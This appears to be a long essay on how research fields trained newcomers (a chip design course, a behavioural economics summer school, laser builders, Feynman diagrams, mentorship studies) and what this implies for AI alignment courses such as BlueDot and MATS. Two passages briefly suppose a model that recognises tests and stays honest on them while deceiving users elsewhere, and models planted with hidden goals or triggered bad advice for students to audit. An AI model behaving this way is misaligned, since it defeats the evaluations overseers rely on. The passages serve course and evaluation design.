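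Conway had been so afraid of becoming tongue-tied at MIT that she wrote out every lecture in full, including each drawing and calculation. These notes became the core of an instructor's guide, along with a course outline and homework. She came to think the notes explained the method more completely than the textbook did.

The next problem was to train teachers. In spring 1979 two of Conway's colleagues, Doug Fairbairn and Dick Lyon, taught an intensive version of the course at PARC and videotaped it. PARC used the tapes that summer in short courses for university teachers, and Mead helped run another at the University of Washington. Every teacher went home with the guide to use as a script. Lyon also drew up a library of standard parts, such as the pads that connect a chip to the outside world and protect it from static electricity, so beginners didn't have to design the trickiest components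 themselves.

### A shared way to make the chips

The new teachers still had no affordable way to get chips made. A prototype normally cost $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months. Conway wanted to promise every university that PARC would return working hardware within a month of the end of term, and Mead told her not to. He worried that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, would get the credit, and he thought each university should deal with manufacturers directly, as he did at Caltech. Conway replied that his way of working relied on personal expertise that nobody had written down. She was surely right, since most of the new teachers did not have Mead's industry contacts.

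She announced the service, and 12 universities joined. Students submitted their designs in a standard file format, which everyone adopted because PARC accepted no other. After the deadline on 4 December 1979, Alan Bell at PARC packed 82 projects by 124 designers into 12 chip layouts on two sets of masks, the stencils that manufacturers use to print circuits. Outside firms made the masks and the chips. PARC cut the chips apart, wired each one for its designer and posted them on 2 January, 29 days after the deadline.

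Conway puts the cost at a few hundred dollars a project. This is plausible, since two production runs at $15,000 to $20,000 each, divided among 82 projects, come to about $370 to $490 a project, not counting PARC staff time.

A different group at PARC repeated the exercise in spring 1980 for 171 projects from 15 universities and research organisations, partly to show that the service no longer depended on its inventors. In early 1981 an institute at the University of Southern California took over the service with DARPA funding, under the name MOSIS.

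### Why the returned chip was a good test

Whether a chip does what its designer intended doesn't depend on the teacher's opinion. When a chip failed, the fault could lie with the student, the textbook, the design rules or the factory, and putting many designs on one wafer made it easier to find out which. If every chip on a wafer failed, or the test patterns printed beside the chips gave the wrong electrical readings, the factory was probably to blame. A mistake that only one student made was probably that student's fault, but if students at several universities made the same mistake, the textbook had probably left something out. If a design obeyed all the rules and still failed, one of the rules was wrong.

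Speed mattered because these findings were useful only while somebody could still act on them. The MIT chips came back in January 1979, just before Conway prepared the final manuscript, and the book came out that September. At the usual pace the chips would have arrived in March or April, when the students would have moved on to other courses and might have forgotten why they had drawn a particular wire.

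The common deadline also let universities see one another's projects, so they competed to produce ambitious ones and borrowed any tool that would help. Two MIT graduate students, Clark Baker and Chris Terman, wrote programs that checked a design for errors before manufacture, and other universities soon used them. Baker's program was especially valuable because it worked out what circuit a student had actually drawn, so the student could compare it with the intended one.

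Conway reports that many of the 82 chips from 1979 worked, but not how many. With that number, we could compare the students of newly trained teachers with Conway's own students at MIT. Without it, we have good evidence that strangers could run the course, but less evidence that they ran it well.

### Was it the course?

Almost all of this story comes from Conway herself. The 1981 lecture is the more reliable source, because she gave it a year after the events, at Mead's own university, to people who could have corrected her. The memoir is more dramatic. In it, a senior academic warns PARC's director that Conway is "crazy", and the founders part ways over the fabrication service. Her accounts also differ in small ways. In the memoir she says 120 universities were teaching the course within two years, while in a separate timeline she gives 113 by 1982–83.

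For an outside history, she refers readers to *Funding a Revolution*, a 1999 book from the US National Research Council about government support for computing research. According to her timeline, the book covers the effects of both the design methods and DARPA's research programme. DARPA's money is therefore an obvious alternative explanation for the course's success, as is demand from industry.

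The number of universities teaching the course rose from 12 to more than 80 only after there was a textbook, a guide for teachers and a batch of student chips to show as examples. By then, demand for chip designers had been growing for most of the 1970s, and Mead had been teaching chip design since 1971. Few universities would have offered the course without that demand. Intel had announced its first microprocessor in 1971, the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, and Hewlett-Packard and the computer maker DEC soon ran the course for their own engineers. Young academics also hoped to make their names in a new area, and students hoped to start companies.

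DARPA's contribution is harder to isolate. It had paid for the ARPANET and for earlier work at Caltech, so the course benefited from its money from the start. However, its main programme of chip research, worth tens of millions of dollars, began in early 1980, too late to explain why the first 12 universities adopted the course. It may explain why some of the next 70 did, but probably not most, because in January 1981 the DARPA-funded fabrication service was for several large research universities and some defence contractors. DARPA probably mattered most in keeping the service going, since Xerox had no obvious reason to continue making chips for university students.

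These figures also suggest that getting chips back mattered less than Conway says. The spring 1980 service had 15 participating organisations, but more than 80 universities taught the course in the following academic year. Many of the new universities must have started without a promise of chips or found a manufacturer themselves. Chips from a dozen universities had already shown that the method worked, and after that a book and a set of lecture notes may have been enough for a teacher to begin.

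There is less evidence about how many students became researchers. Randy Bryant, who took the MIT course in 1978, developed a new way of simulating chips, and by 1983 Intel was using his group's software. Jim Clark was new to chip design in 1979, and his project led to the company Silicon Graphics. Ron Rivest, a theoretical computer scientist, took the course that autumn and within a year had designed an encryption chip with colleagues. But Clark and Rivest were already professors, so the course changed what they worked on rather than making them researchers. Conway names these successes but doesn't report what became of the other designers. She has published the names of all 32 MIT students, though, so a historian could still work out what share of that class became researchers.

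### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact has spread alignment teaching in much the same way, with a public curriculum and many facilitators. Discussion groups have about eight members, and each course takes 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several. BlueDot's *Facilitator Training* course teaches people to lead these discussions. Local groups may also run the courses themselves. For example, AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* follows BlueDot's curriculum on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026. It has 10 to 12 people and a local facilitator, with the option of holding discussions in French.

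BlueDot gives such groups its discussion documents and most of its software, according to *Running Versions of Our Courses (2026)*, but it doesn't host the software for them or offer much technical support. BlueDot's Adam Jones says it tried working more closely with a few groups and found that a third party can add more work than it saves, partly because local groups want different things. This seems to differ from Conway's experience because her service did the one job that no university could do cheaply alone, whereas a local organiser can recruit participants and book a room without help from London or San Francisco.

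BlueDot has grown as fast as the chip course did. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. With a staff of 20, it has now trained more than 10,000 people, although that total includes people who studied governance or biosecurity. Other large introductory courses are appearing too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, announced a free one on the teaching platform Coursera in October.

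Many people who start do not finish. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session, 50% submitted a project and 28% submitted one that the judges rated highly. That course lasted four months, so today's shorter courses may well have higher completion rates. Participants learned the main techniques well, but their research taste (the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones) mostly went from "poor" to "okay", which is about what one would expect from a reading course followed by a 20-hour project.

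BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 talent programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), objects that BlueDot publishes no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. The definition is probably broad, as with BlueDot's count of alumni in AI safety jobs. A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, which is more than the roughly 2,000 people BlueDot had estimated in *Startup studio* were working full-time on AI safety worldwide.

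BlueDot has reached more than 10,000 people, and perhaps a quarter of those who take a course with a project produce something decent. The number who became productive researchers is unknown, but it is probably a small fraction. That doesn't make the courses bad introductions, since they also have to serve future civil servants and company founders. BlueDot seems to have concluded that people need more than an introduction. It now offers a 30-hour technical project with weekly mentoring, and BlueDot Impact's *Programs* page advertises an eight-week residential fellowship for early 2027.

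### What could play the part of the chip

*Course portfolio vision* describes how BlueDot interviewed more than 50 experts about what the field needed when it redesigned its courses. To evaluate its courses, BlueDot has relied on ratings, attendance and judges, all of which are hard to interpret. In June 2024 the session on interpretability received the highest ratings for its readings but also the most complaints, mainly that it was too difficult. Attendance at the eighth session had fallen from 71% to 67% since the March course. BlueDot suspected this was because it had added an extra week, but couldn't be sure.

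Judged projects are better evidence, but they have similar problems. The share of submissions rated highly rose from 42% in March to 56% in June. Between the two courses, BlueDot gave participants a template for writing up their work, showed them examples of good projects and began to hire judges more formally. The research may have improved, participants may have learned what the judges liked, or the new judges may have been more generous. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* found that 27% of doctoral students in the March course produced a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdoctoral researchers and professors. Professors may just have had less free time, as BlueDot also suspected, since they seem unlikely to be worse at research.

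Replication comes closer to what the chip provided. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists participants' projects, including one that reproduces a published study of whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. If most students on a course can reproduce a result, a student who can't has probably made a mistake. If none of them can, either the instructions are incomplete or the original finding is wrong. Replication also supplies the independent checks that alignment research lacks. But the student knows the expected answer and may keep adjusting the experiment until it appears.

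Model organisms would avoid this problem if the organisers kept the planted faults secret. They could train one model to give bad advice whenever a user mentions a certain company, train another to pursue a hidden goal, and leave a third unaltered. Students at many universities would examine the models, submit their findings by a common deadline and then learn the answers. The unaltered model would show which students report faults that don't exist. If no student found the hidden goal, the methods in the textbook would be inadequate, which would be as useful for researchers to know as for teachers.

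This exercise would also suit a central service. A group of 12 people in Montréal is unlikely to have the skill and computing power to train faulty models and keep the answers secret, but the cost per student would be small if a hundred such groups used the same models. A funder would do better to pay for this service than to help those groups with their timetables.

### Where fast feedback would reward the wrong thing

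Unlike a transistor, a language model might behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose a course asks students to make a model more honest and marks their work with a standard set of questions. The model could learn to recognise such questions and answer them honestly while still deceiving users elsewhere. The students would then receive full marks for a method that had made the dishonesty harder to detect. New questions would help only if the model couldn't recognise them as a test too.

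It is therefore safer to grade students on whether they find a known fault than on whether they make a model appear well behaved. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so courses should probably also change the type of fault often and without warning, although this would make results from different years harder to compare.

Quick tests would also influence which problems newcomers choose. Participants in BlueDot's June 2024 course complained that 20 hours was too little for a substantial project, and even a whole term would not be enough for much of the conceptual work in alignment. If beginners get clear results only by auditing small models, more of them will go on to do that work, whether or not the field needs it. Chip design ran less of this risk because students' projects were the same kind of work as engineers' jobs, which nobody can yet say of alignment exercises.

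A course also should not grade students on whether their projects work. Guy Steele's LISP microprocessor was one of the chips from the 1978 class that did not work. Yet other computer architects talked about it more than any other project, and Conway believes it persuaded several of them at Stanford and Berkeley to design chips themselves. If the course had given credit only for working chips, Steele would have learned to attempt something easier.

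## Residential schools that tie newcomers to a research community

The chip design course reached more than 80 universities because a teacher could run it from a textbook and a set of notes. Behavioural economics grew partly through a residential school instead. Roughly every second summer since 1994, about 30 young economists have spent a week or two living alongside some of the field's leading researchers. The field uses psychology to explain choices that standard economic models get wrong. For example, many people would cross town to save $50 on a toaster but not on a television.

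### The grants that came first

The central collaboration in behavioural economics began without a grant. In 1976 Richard Thaler was an economist without tenure who kept a list of behaviour that economic theory couldn't explain, and he didn't know what to do with it. At a conference he heard about Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two psychologists who had shown that people's errors of judgement are often predictable. According to CASBS, a research centre at Stanford where Kahneman spent the 1977–78 academic year, Thaler talked his way into a visiting post at a nearby institute. He and Kahneman took long walks and taught each other their subjects. During that year Thaler decided to stake his career on combining economics and psychology.

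Eric Wanner, who joined the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in 1982, asked Kahneman and Tversky how a foundation could bring psychology and economics together. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, Kahneman doubted that anyone could "spend a lot of money honestly" on the project. He advised against funding psychologists who wanted to influence economics and suggested supporting the few economists willing to be influenced by psychology. In 1983, Wanner's first grant in the area paid for Thaler to spend a sabbatical year with Kahneman in Vancouver. Kahneman later credited the Russell Sage Foundation with this grant, but Wanner was still at Sloan, so the money was almost certainly Sloan's.

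Thaler has said that behavioural economics "really crystallized" for him that year. In 1986 he, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published articles on how people's sense of fairness affects prices and wages. According to the National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023), a review of the field for policymakers, these articles helped the field grow. But the grant went to someone who had already worked with Kahneman and chosen his own research direction. It gave the two of them time, and it would probably have achieved much less with an economist who was merely curious.

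Wanner later became president of the Russell Sage Foundation, which put $8.3 million into behavioural economics between 1986 and about 2011, or roughly $330,000 a year. Wanner recalled that finance economists at a 1986 conference in Chicago tried to discredit the new work by ridiculing it. The foundation decided to close its original programme in 1992 (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022, *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications*). A committee of leading behavioural economists, the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, then became the field's main promoter. It gave doctoral students and recent graduates small research grants, usually up to $7,500, enough to pay the subjects of a modest experiment.

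### Life at the summer institute

The summer institute was Kahneman's idea. At first it lasted two weeks and took advanced graduate students and junior faculty. There were few rules, but everyone had to come to lunch because Wanner wanted participants to talk to one another. "I was a big believer in lunch," he says in Behavioral Scientist's *What the Founding of Behavioral Economics Teaches Us*. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the first students and now a prominent economist, thought the school worked because people came from different fields and each knew things the others didn't.

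David Laibson, another former student, has run the institute with Matthew Rabin since 2004. The Russell Sage Foundation's timetable for 2018 has 29 lectures of 70 minutes, or about 34 hours. The lecturers also offered about 30 hours of individual appointments, roughly one hour for each participant. There were also group discussions and a final lecture called "Going Forth and Doing Research". An hour is very little supervision, but a student could use it to ask whether an idea was worth a year's work, then argue about the answer over dinner with people who would be working in the same field for decades.

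The lectures mattered more in the 1990s, when most universities did not teach the subject. Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, told CASBS that by 1998 or 2000 there were enough good papers to build a doctoral course on, which was less true in 1994. The early institutes therefore gave students both a course that most universities lacked and a community, and we cannot tell from their students' success which of the two helped them more.

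A year at CASBS in 1997–98 separates them better, because nobody there needed the lectures. Camerer, Rabin, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec stayed for the whole year, and Thaler for half of it. They met every week to discuss drafts and invited 13 outside speakers. Loewenstein estimates that the year produced ten or more papers, and Camerer guesses that it tripled the speed at which many of them were finished. These are fond memories, collected by the centre that hosted the group. The year probably did speed up their work, but the five already knew how to do research, liked one another and had worked together in various combinations for years.

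### What a place costs

The Russell Sage Foundation awarded $127,025 for the 1996 institute (*1996 Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics*) and $199,998 for the latest one, in 2026 (*2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute*). The 2026 institute was for about 30 people, so it cost roughly $6,700 per person. If the 1996 institute was the same size, it cost about $4,200 per person, or around $9,000 at today's prices. The institute has since been shortened from two weeks to about nine days, so its real cost per day has risen only a little.

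This is cheap because universities had already paid for participants' research training, at a cost many times higher than $6,700. The Russell Sage Foundation's announcement, *Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics*, restricted places in 2026 to doctoral students who had finished at least one year and people who had received their doctorates since May 2024. Participants also had to cover part of their own travel costs.

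They also had an academic job market to enter. The founders had published in the leading general journals and refused to start a small one of their own, so an economics department could judge a behavioural candidate by its usual standards. The institute did not have to teach anyone research from scratch or create jobs.

### Did most of the leaders attend?

The foundation states that most leaders in behavioural economics have been students at one of its institutes. It names Laibson, Mullainathan and the finance researcher Terrance Odean as examples, but the award notice does not define "leader" or give a count.

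The statement cannot apply to the founders, who were the teachers, and it is not true of some of the next generation. Svorenčík and Truc name Camerer, Loewenstein and Ernst Fehr as leading figures who followed Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler. Camerer and Loewenstein had joined the Sloan and Sage programmes as young researchers before the institute existed, and Fehr came from experimental economics in Europe. The statement is quite plausible for people who trained after 1994. There have been 16 institutes, so about 480 people have attended, which is a lot for a specialty of this size. Europe may be an exception. Economists in America working without European co-authors wrote about 75% of the field's articles in the 1980s but only 30% by the end of the 2010s, and cities such as Zurich, Amsterdam and Bonn now have their own graduate programmes.

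Even if the statement is true, it describes the institute's reach, not its effect. Suppose the field has 50 leaders of the right age and 30 of them attended. The institute then reached 60% of the leaders, but only 30 of its 480 alumni, about 6%, became leaders. We can't tell from either percentage what those 30 would have done without the institute. The foundation asks for applicants' grades, their approximate rank in their doctoral class and a comparison with previous participants. If the organisers picked the most promising young economists each time, most later leaders would have attended even if the institute had no effect on their careers.

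Independent evidence is hard to find. Camerer called the programme the best social-science investment any foundation has made, but he had benefited from it and taught at the institute. The National Academies judged the summer camps to be as important to the field as its early studies of real markets and savings. That judgement is more independent, although Sloan helped to fund the committee that made it, and the committee did not measure the camps' effect. The foundation could measure it by finding out what happened to the applicants it nearly accepted.

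The history of an older group of behavioural economists suggests that meetings alone were not enough. From the 1950s, Herbert Simon and George Katona each led research under the name of behavioural economics. Simon argued that people settle for choices that are good enough, and Katona surveyed consumers. Their followers had a journal from 1972, and in 1982 economists of several schools founded a society, which soon had an annual conference. Yet the group stayed on the margins of economics. In the 1950s and 1960s, the University of Michigan had four separate programmes joining economics to psychology, and the researchers in each mostly ignored the other three despite sharing a campus.

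Historians have several explanations for why Thaler's group did better, and Svorenčík and Truc give them about equal weight. The group modified economists' existing mathematical models instead of replacing them. It published where economists would see the work. It also arrived when parts of economic theory were in trouble and the discipline was turning towards data and experiments. The institute therefore probably sped up the growth of a field that already had a way into the mainstream. A similar two-week program probably couldn't have done the same for Katona's students.

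### What happens when researchers meet

Better evidence comes from the American Political Science Association's annual meeting in New Orleans in August 2012, which was cancelled at less than 48 hours' notice because of Hurricane Isaac. The association had already published the programme, so researchers know who would have met. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin compared what these people went on to write with what participants wrote after earlier meetings, using a similar conference in the Midwest to account for changes across the discipline.

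About one participant in six normally goes on to write a paper with someone else from the conference, not counting the co-authors they came with. The cancellation cut this share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The losses were mainly between people at different institutions, and they were clearest among those working on closely related topics. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that 76 of an expected 624 joint papers were lost, although the study counts pairs of collaborators rather than papers. The loss amounts to one partnership for every 55 people on the programme.

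Campos and colleagues found no significant change in how much people published overall after their conference was cancelled. They seem to have written with others instead of fellow participants. When participants did work together, their articles appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on average, so meeting in person may help researchers find better partners. The median participant had never published in the journals studied, which makes the results relevant to newcomers. For participants without such publications, missing the conference had only a weak and unclear effect on whether they published later.

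Conferences also make work better known. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) used the same cancellation and found that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

Random assignment gives a cleaner test. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with Harvard Medical School on a grant competition for medical imaging research. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012 and apply with at least one partner. The organisers randomly assigned 402 researchers to 12 rooms, where they spent 90 minutes looking at one another's posters. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with every participant's contact details and poster, so pairs who had shared a room differed from other pairs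 only in having met.

Two researchers from the same room had a 0.28% chance of applying together, compared with 0.16% for two from different rooms. That is a 75% increase, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 112%. The absolute effect was small. The 12 rooms contained about 6,500 pairs, so the extra 0.12 percentage points comes to about eight additional partnerships. Even so, these researchers already worked for the same university and its hospitals, mostly within a few miles of one another, and many had evidently not found suitable partners by themselves.

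*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same Harvard event further, covering 15,817 pairs of participants. It used badge records of whom people talked to and followed their publications for six years. According to the summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, scientists who interacted wrote 1.2 more papers together when their interests partly overlapped. This fits the hurricane result and Mullainathan's explanation of why the summer school worked, since its participants shared a subject but had different backgrounds.

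A residential school should have a stronger effect per person than any of these events. The 2012 political science meeting would have had almost nine million possible pairs of attendees, most of whom would never have spoken. A school of 30 people has only 435 pairs, and all of them can talk over two weeks of shared meals. But these studies measured new partnerships among people who mostly had research posts already. They are good evidence that meeting changes whom a researcher works with, but much weaker evidence that it turns an interested person into a researcher.

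### Alignment's workshops and offices

Alignment researchers have many places to meet. Constellation runs a shared office in Berkeley where staff of several safety organisations work beside visiting researchers. The London Initiative for Safe AI opened a similar office in 2023, and ARENA teaches there. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, holds alignment workshops alongside large machine-learning conferences, so conference attendees can easily join. ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, first met for several days in Berkeley in 2024. Like the phage meetings, these events let people hear about results before publication.

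There is little outcome data beyond the two hiring processes that ARENA credits to its latest course or its office. Surveys of what brought people into the field have the same weakness as the Russell Sage Foundation's claim about leaders. The Harvard experiment provides some indirect support for shared offices. Working in the same hospital was associated with an increase in joint applications about three times as large as the increase from spending 90 minutes in the same room. But the researchers were not randomly assigned to hospitals, and the four groups at Michigan show that neighbours can ignore one another for years.

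Alignment offices also have to provide a base that the summer institute's participants already had. Those participants went home to universities where they had a desk, a supervisor and usually several years of funding. Someone who finishes an alignment fellowship may have none of these. For that person, a desk in Berkeley or London takes the place of a university department. Losing it can mean leaving the field, a problem that a two-week school would not solve.

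The institute would need almost no changes to suit a different group, doctoral students and new professors in machine learning who are curious about alignment. They have research training and somewhere to work, and they can apply for ordinary jobs in universities and companies. Kahneman's advice to support economists who were willing to be influenced applies well to them. At the Russell Sage Foundation's prices, a school for 30 of them would cost about $200,000. Researchers outside the safety organisations already write many of the papers on AI safety, so teaching this group looks like a better use of a residential school than more introductory teaching for people with no research post to return to.

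Mathematicians are another possible audience for residential schools. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) is written for working mathematicians with no experience of the field and sets open problems for each branch of mathematics. In one problem, two programs can read each other's code, and the mathematician must find how long a proof they need to be able to search for before they are sure to cooperate. The list costs almost nothing and can reach a mathematician anywhere. But someone who solves a problem alone may have nobody nearby who can say whether the answer matters for real AI systems, or what to try next. A week with alignment researchers could provide that guidance, and the list would give them specific problems to discuss.

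The choice of whom to invite deserves some care. Svorenčík and Truc describe the Roundtable as both a gatekeeper and a builder of the community, and today's behavioural economists rarely cite the older traditions that shared their name. Alignment researchers already have little contact with people who study AI ethics. The hurricane did the most damage to partnerships between institutions, so a workshop that mainly reunites people from one Berkeley office probably loses much of the benefit of meeting.

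Organisers could measure some of this by seating people at random and checking later who worked together. One event would not be enough, because a workshop of 200 people at tables of ten has only 900 pairs who share a table, and an effect as large as Harvard's would add about one partnership. Changing the seating at every meal would help, but organisers would still have to pool results from several workshops over a few years to tell the effect from chance.

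## Research apprenticeship and tacit knowledge

Most participants in the behavioural economists' summer institute had a supervisor at home, but people who have just finished ARENA or a BlueDot course often don't. Much of what a researcher knows is hard to teach in a course. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people pass on by working together and don't fully write down. A study of laser builders and a history of a method of calculation show how much can depend on it.

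### Seven laboratories and a laser

In 1970 Harry Collins, a master's student in sociology, searched the laboratories of the University of Essex for a thesis topic. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he found a group trying to copy a new type of laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the same device through other laboratories.

A TEA laser produces its beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary atmospheric pressure. It is difficult to pass an electrical discharge evenly through gas that dense, because the current tends to jump across in a single arc. The designers solved this by firing pulses too short for an arc to form, across the tube instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few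 days. The laser suited a study of learning because it was clear whether a builder had succeeded.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven and later at five more in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. People learned by visiting a laboratory with a working laser, telephoning it or exchanging staff. Collins traced 12 transfers of this kind, four of which involved somebody working at the other laboratory for a while. Having the information was not enough to teach someone else. People twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

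Even the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory sent out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be very precise. Another group tried to machine them to that standard and failed, and Collins estimates that talking to its neighbours would have saved it perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

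Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the failures, because some laboratories held information back. A member of the Canadian team told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British universities competed with one another, and their scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. Fuller articles might have taught more than the early ones did. One later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

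Collins concedes that he chose a favourable case, because the field was new and the skill was visible in the apparatus. But he found a similar problem in an older kind of experiment. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Collins (2001) attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### How physicists learned Feynman diagrams

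In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, Kaiser tested whether theory is easier to pass on in writing than experimental work, since it doesn't require manual skill with equipment. His test case was Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to calculate how particles interact.

Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. They may exchange any number of photons, and the full answer is a sum over all the possibilities. Each exchange multiplies a term by e², where e is the charge of the electron, and e² is about 1/137 in suitable units. A term with two photons is therefore less than a hundredth the size of a term with one, so a physicist can stop after a few terms and still get a good approximation. But the number of terms grows quickly. In the 1930s, a student who attempted only the first round of corrections faced hundreds of terms, some of them four or five lines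 of algebra long.

Physicists used Richard Feynman's diagrams to keep track of the terms. A straight line stands for a moving electron, a wavy line for a photon, and each point where they meet contributes one factor of e. To include two-photon exchanges, a physicist draws the nine possible diagrams, translates each into an integral by fixed rules, and adds the results.

Feynman presented his diagram method to 28 leading theorists in 1948, and hardly any of them could follow it. His younger colleague Freeman Dyson had talked with him for months, including on a drive across America, and soon published step-by-step rules for using it. In the autumn of 1948 Dyson joined 11 other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Their building wasn't finished, so they shared one office for much of the term, and Dyson taught the others to calculate with the diagrams. They then took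 teaching jobs around the country and trained their own students.

In the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, 114 authors used Feynman diagrams between 1949 and 1954. The Princeton group and people they had trained submitted more than four-fifths of the articles. All but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. According to Kaiser's lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare, 37% of first-time users were graduate students and 45% were postdoctoral researchers. Dyson's rules were in print throughout, but departments with no link to the network did not use the diagrams. One member of the Princeton group had to advise a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody there could teach the method.

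These figures alone can't show that contact was necessary. Princeton attracted very able young theorists, and anyone keen to use the diagrams would have looked for someone who understood them. The Soviet Union gives a better comparison, because politics, rather than a lack of ability or interest, had isolated its physicists. They took up the diagrams about as quickly as physicists in other countries only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s. This evidence is also inconclusive, since the Cold War restricted more than personal contact. The first textbook didn't appear until 1955, so Kaiser's data show that research articles were a poor substitute for a teacher, but not that a good textbook would have been a poor substitute too.

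The chip design course suggests that a well-tested book can sometimes replace much of the teaching done in person, but its students could also learn from whether their chips worked. Someone working alone from Dyson's rules had no such check. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers exchanged long letters to find out why they kept getting different answers to what should have been the same calculation.

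A new alignment project is more like the calculation in those letters than like an ARENA exercise. When something looks odd, the student may not know which of several reasonable steps went wrong.

### What a supervisor passes on

How to choose a problem is probably the most important thing a newcomer learns from a supervisor. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organisations need, and reported that "research taste" may be both the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It includes finding a promising direction, reducing it to a manageable project and deciding what to do next without constant guidance. BlueDot's alignment course improved this skill only slightly. A lecture can list the features of a good problem, but a newcomer also needs someone to say that this idea will take two years, or that another group tried it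 in the spring without success. The Pennsylvania student received sound but unwelcome advice of this kind.

Supervisors also teach people to notice a bad result. Suppose a student trains a probe to detect when a language model is lying, and it gives the right answer 95% of the time. A supervisor who has seen such numbers before may ask whether the false statements in the test were longer than the true ones. If they were, the probe is detecting long sentences instead of lies. A course can teach that experiments need controls, but the student still has to think of checking sentence length. In Collins's example from laser building, a scientist at the Canadian laboratory needed his previous experience to see that another group's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everyone then thought unimportant.

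Even well-taught researchers can make mistakes that go unnoticed for years. Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, two of the theorists Dyson had tutored, used the diagrams to calculate how strongly a magnetic field affects an electron. Their answer agreed very well with experiment, which made the work look more reliable than it was. Eight years passed before other physicists found several algebraic errors in it, and the corrections changed only the fifth decimal place.

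Knowing when to stop is harder to teach because the right moment depends on the project. The laboratory that struggled with its electrodes should have settled for a rougher shape much earlier. One British group built a laser it believed was an exact copy of a working one, couldn't make it run and gave up, though an experienced visitor might have fixed it in a day. An alignment researcher who can explain most of a model's behaviour on some task must also decide whether to continue. The unexplained part may be noise, or it may be the only interesting thing in the experiment. Someone who has finished several such projects can make a reasonable guess, and a newcomer who hears that guess and sees how it turns out will make a better guess next time.

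This kind of learning is slow, which is the main reason it is hard to provide in a course. The student has to make a decision, work with its consequences for some weeks, and then discuss them with someone who knows the project.

### Mentors and their students' later careers

Larger studies follow thousands of mentors and students, although they can't observe what the mentors passed on. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, used academic family trees of nearly 40,000 scientists, who published about 1.2 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They compared students of future winners of scientific prizes with students of mentors who had similar records at the time but did not later win one. The students had trained before the award, so the prize could not have attracted better applicants. The future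 prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely as the others to win a prize, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become a star of their field.

Mentoring may not have caused all of this large difference. Able students may recognise an exceptional scientist before prize committees do, and prizewinners can nominate their former students. Only cases in which chance decides who gets or loses a supervisor can separate these explanations.

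The number of students a mentor takes on may matter as well. *The Role of Mentorship in Protégé Performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) examined records of mathematicians' doctoral students. Students of mathematicians who trained few people went on to train 37% more students than expected. When mathematicians trained many, their early students trained 29% more than expected, but students from the last third of the mentor's career trained 31% fewer. In mathematics, training more students tends to go with doing good research, but it is not a direct measure of it. Busy senior mentors may have had less time for each student, which would explain the pattern.

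*Intellectual Synthesis in Mentorship Determines Success in Academic Careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut et al., 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained under both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. The postdoctoral mentor was the better predictor of later success. Researchers also did better when their own work combined different expertise from their two mentors. This is encouraging for people who come to alignment after a doctorate in something else, since they will usually have had a mentor in each field.

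### How MATS works

MATS is the largest alignment apprenticeship. It had supported more than 630 researchers by the second half of 2026, according to its announcement of a new residency. Its mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and many smaller organisations.

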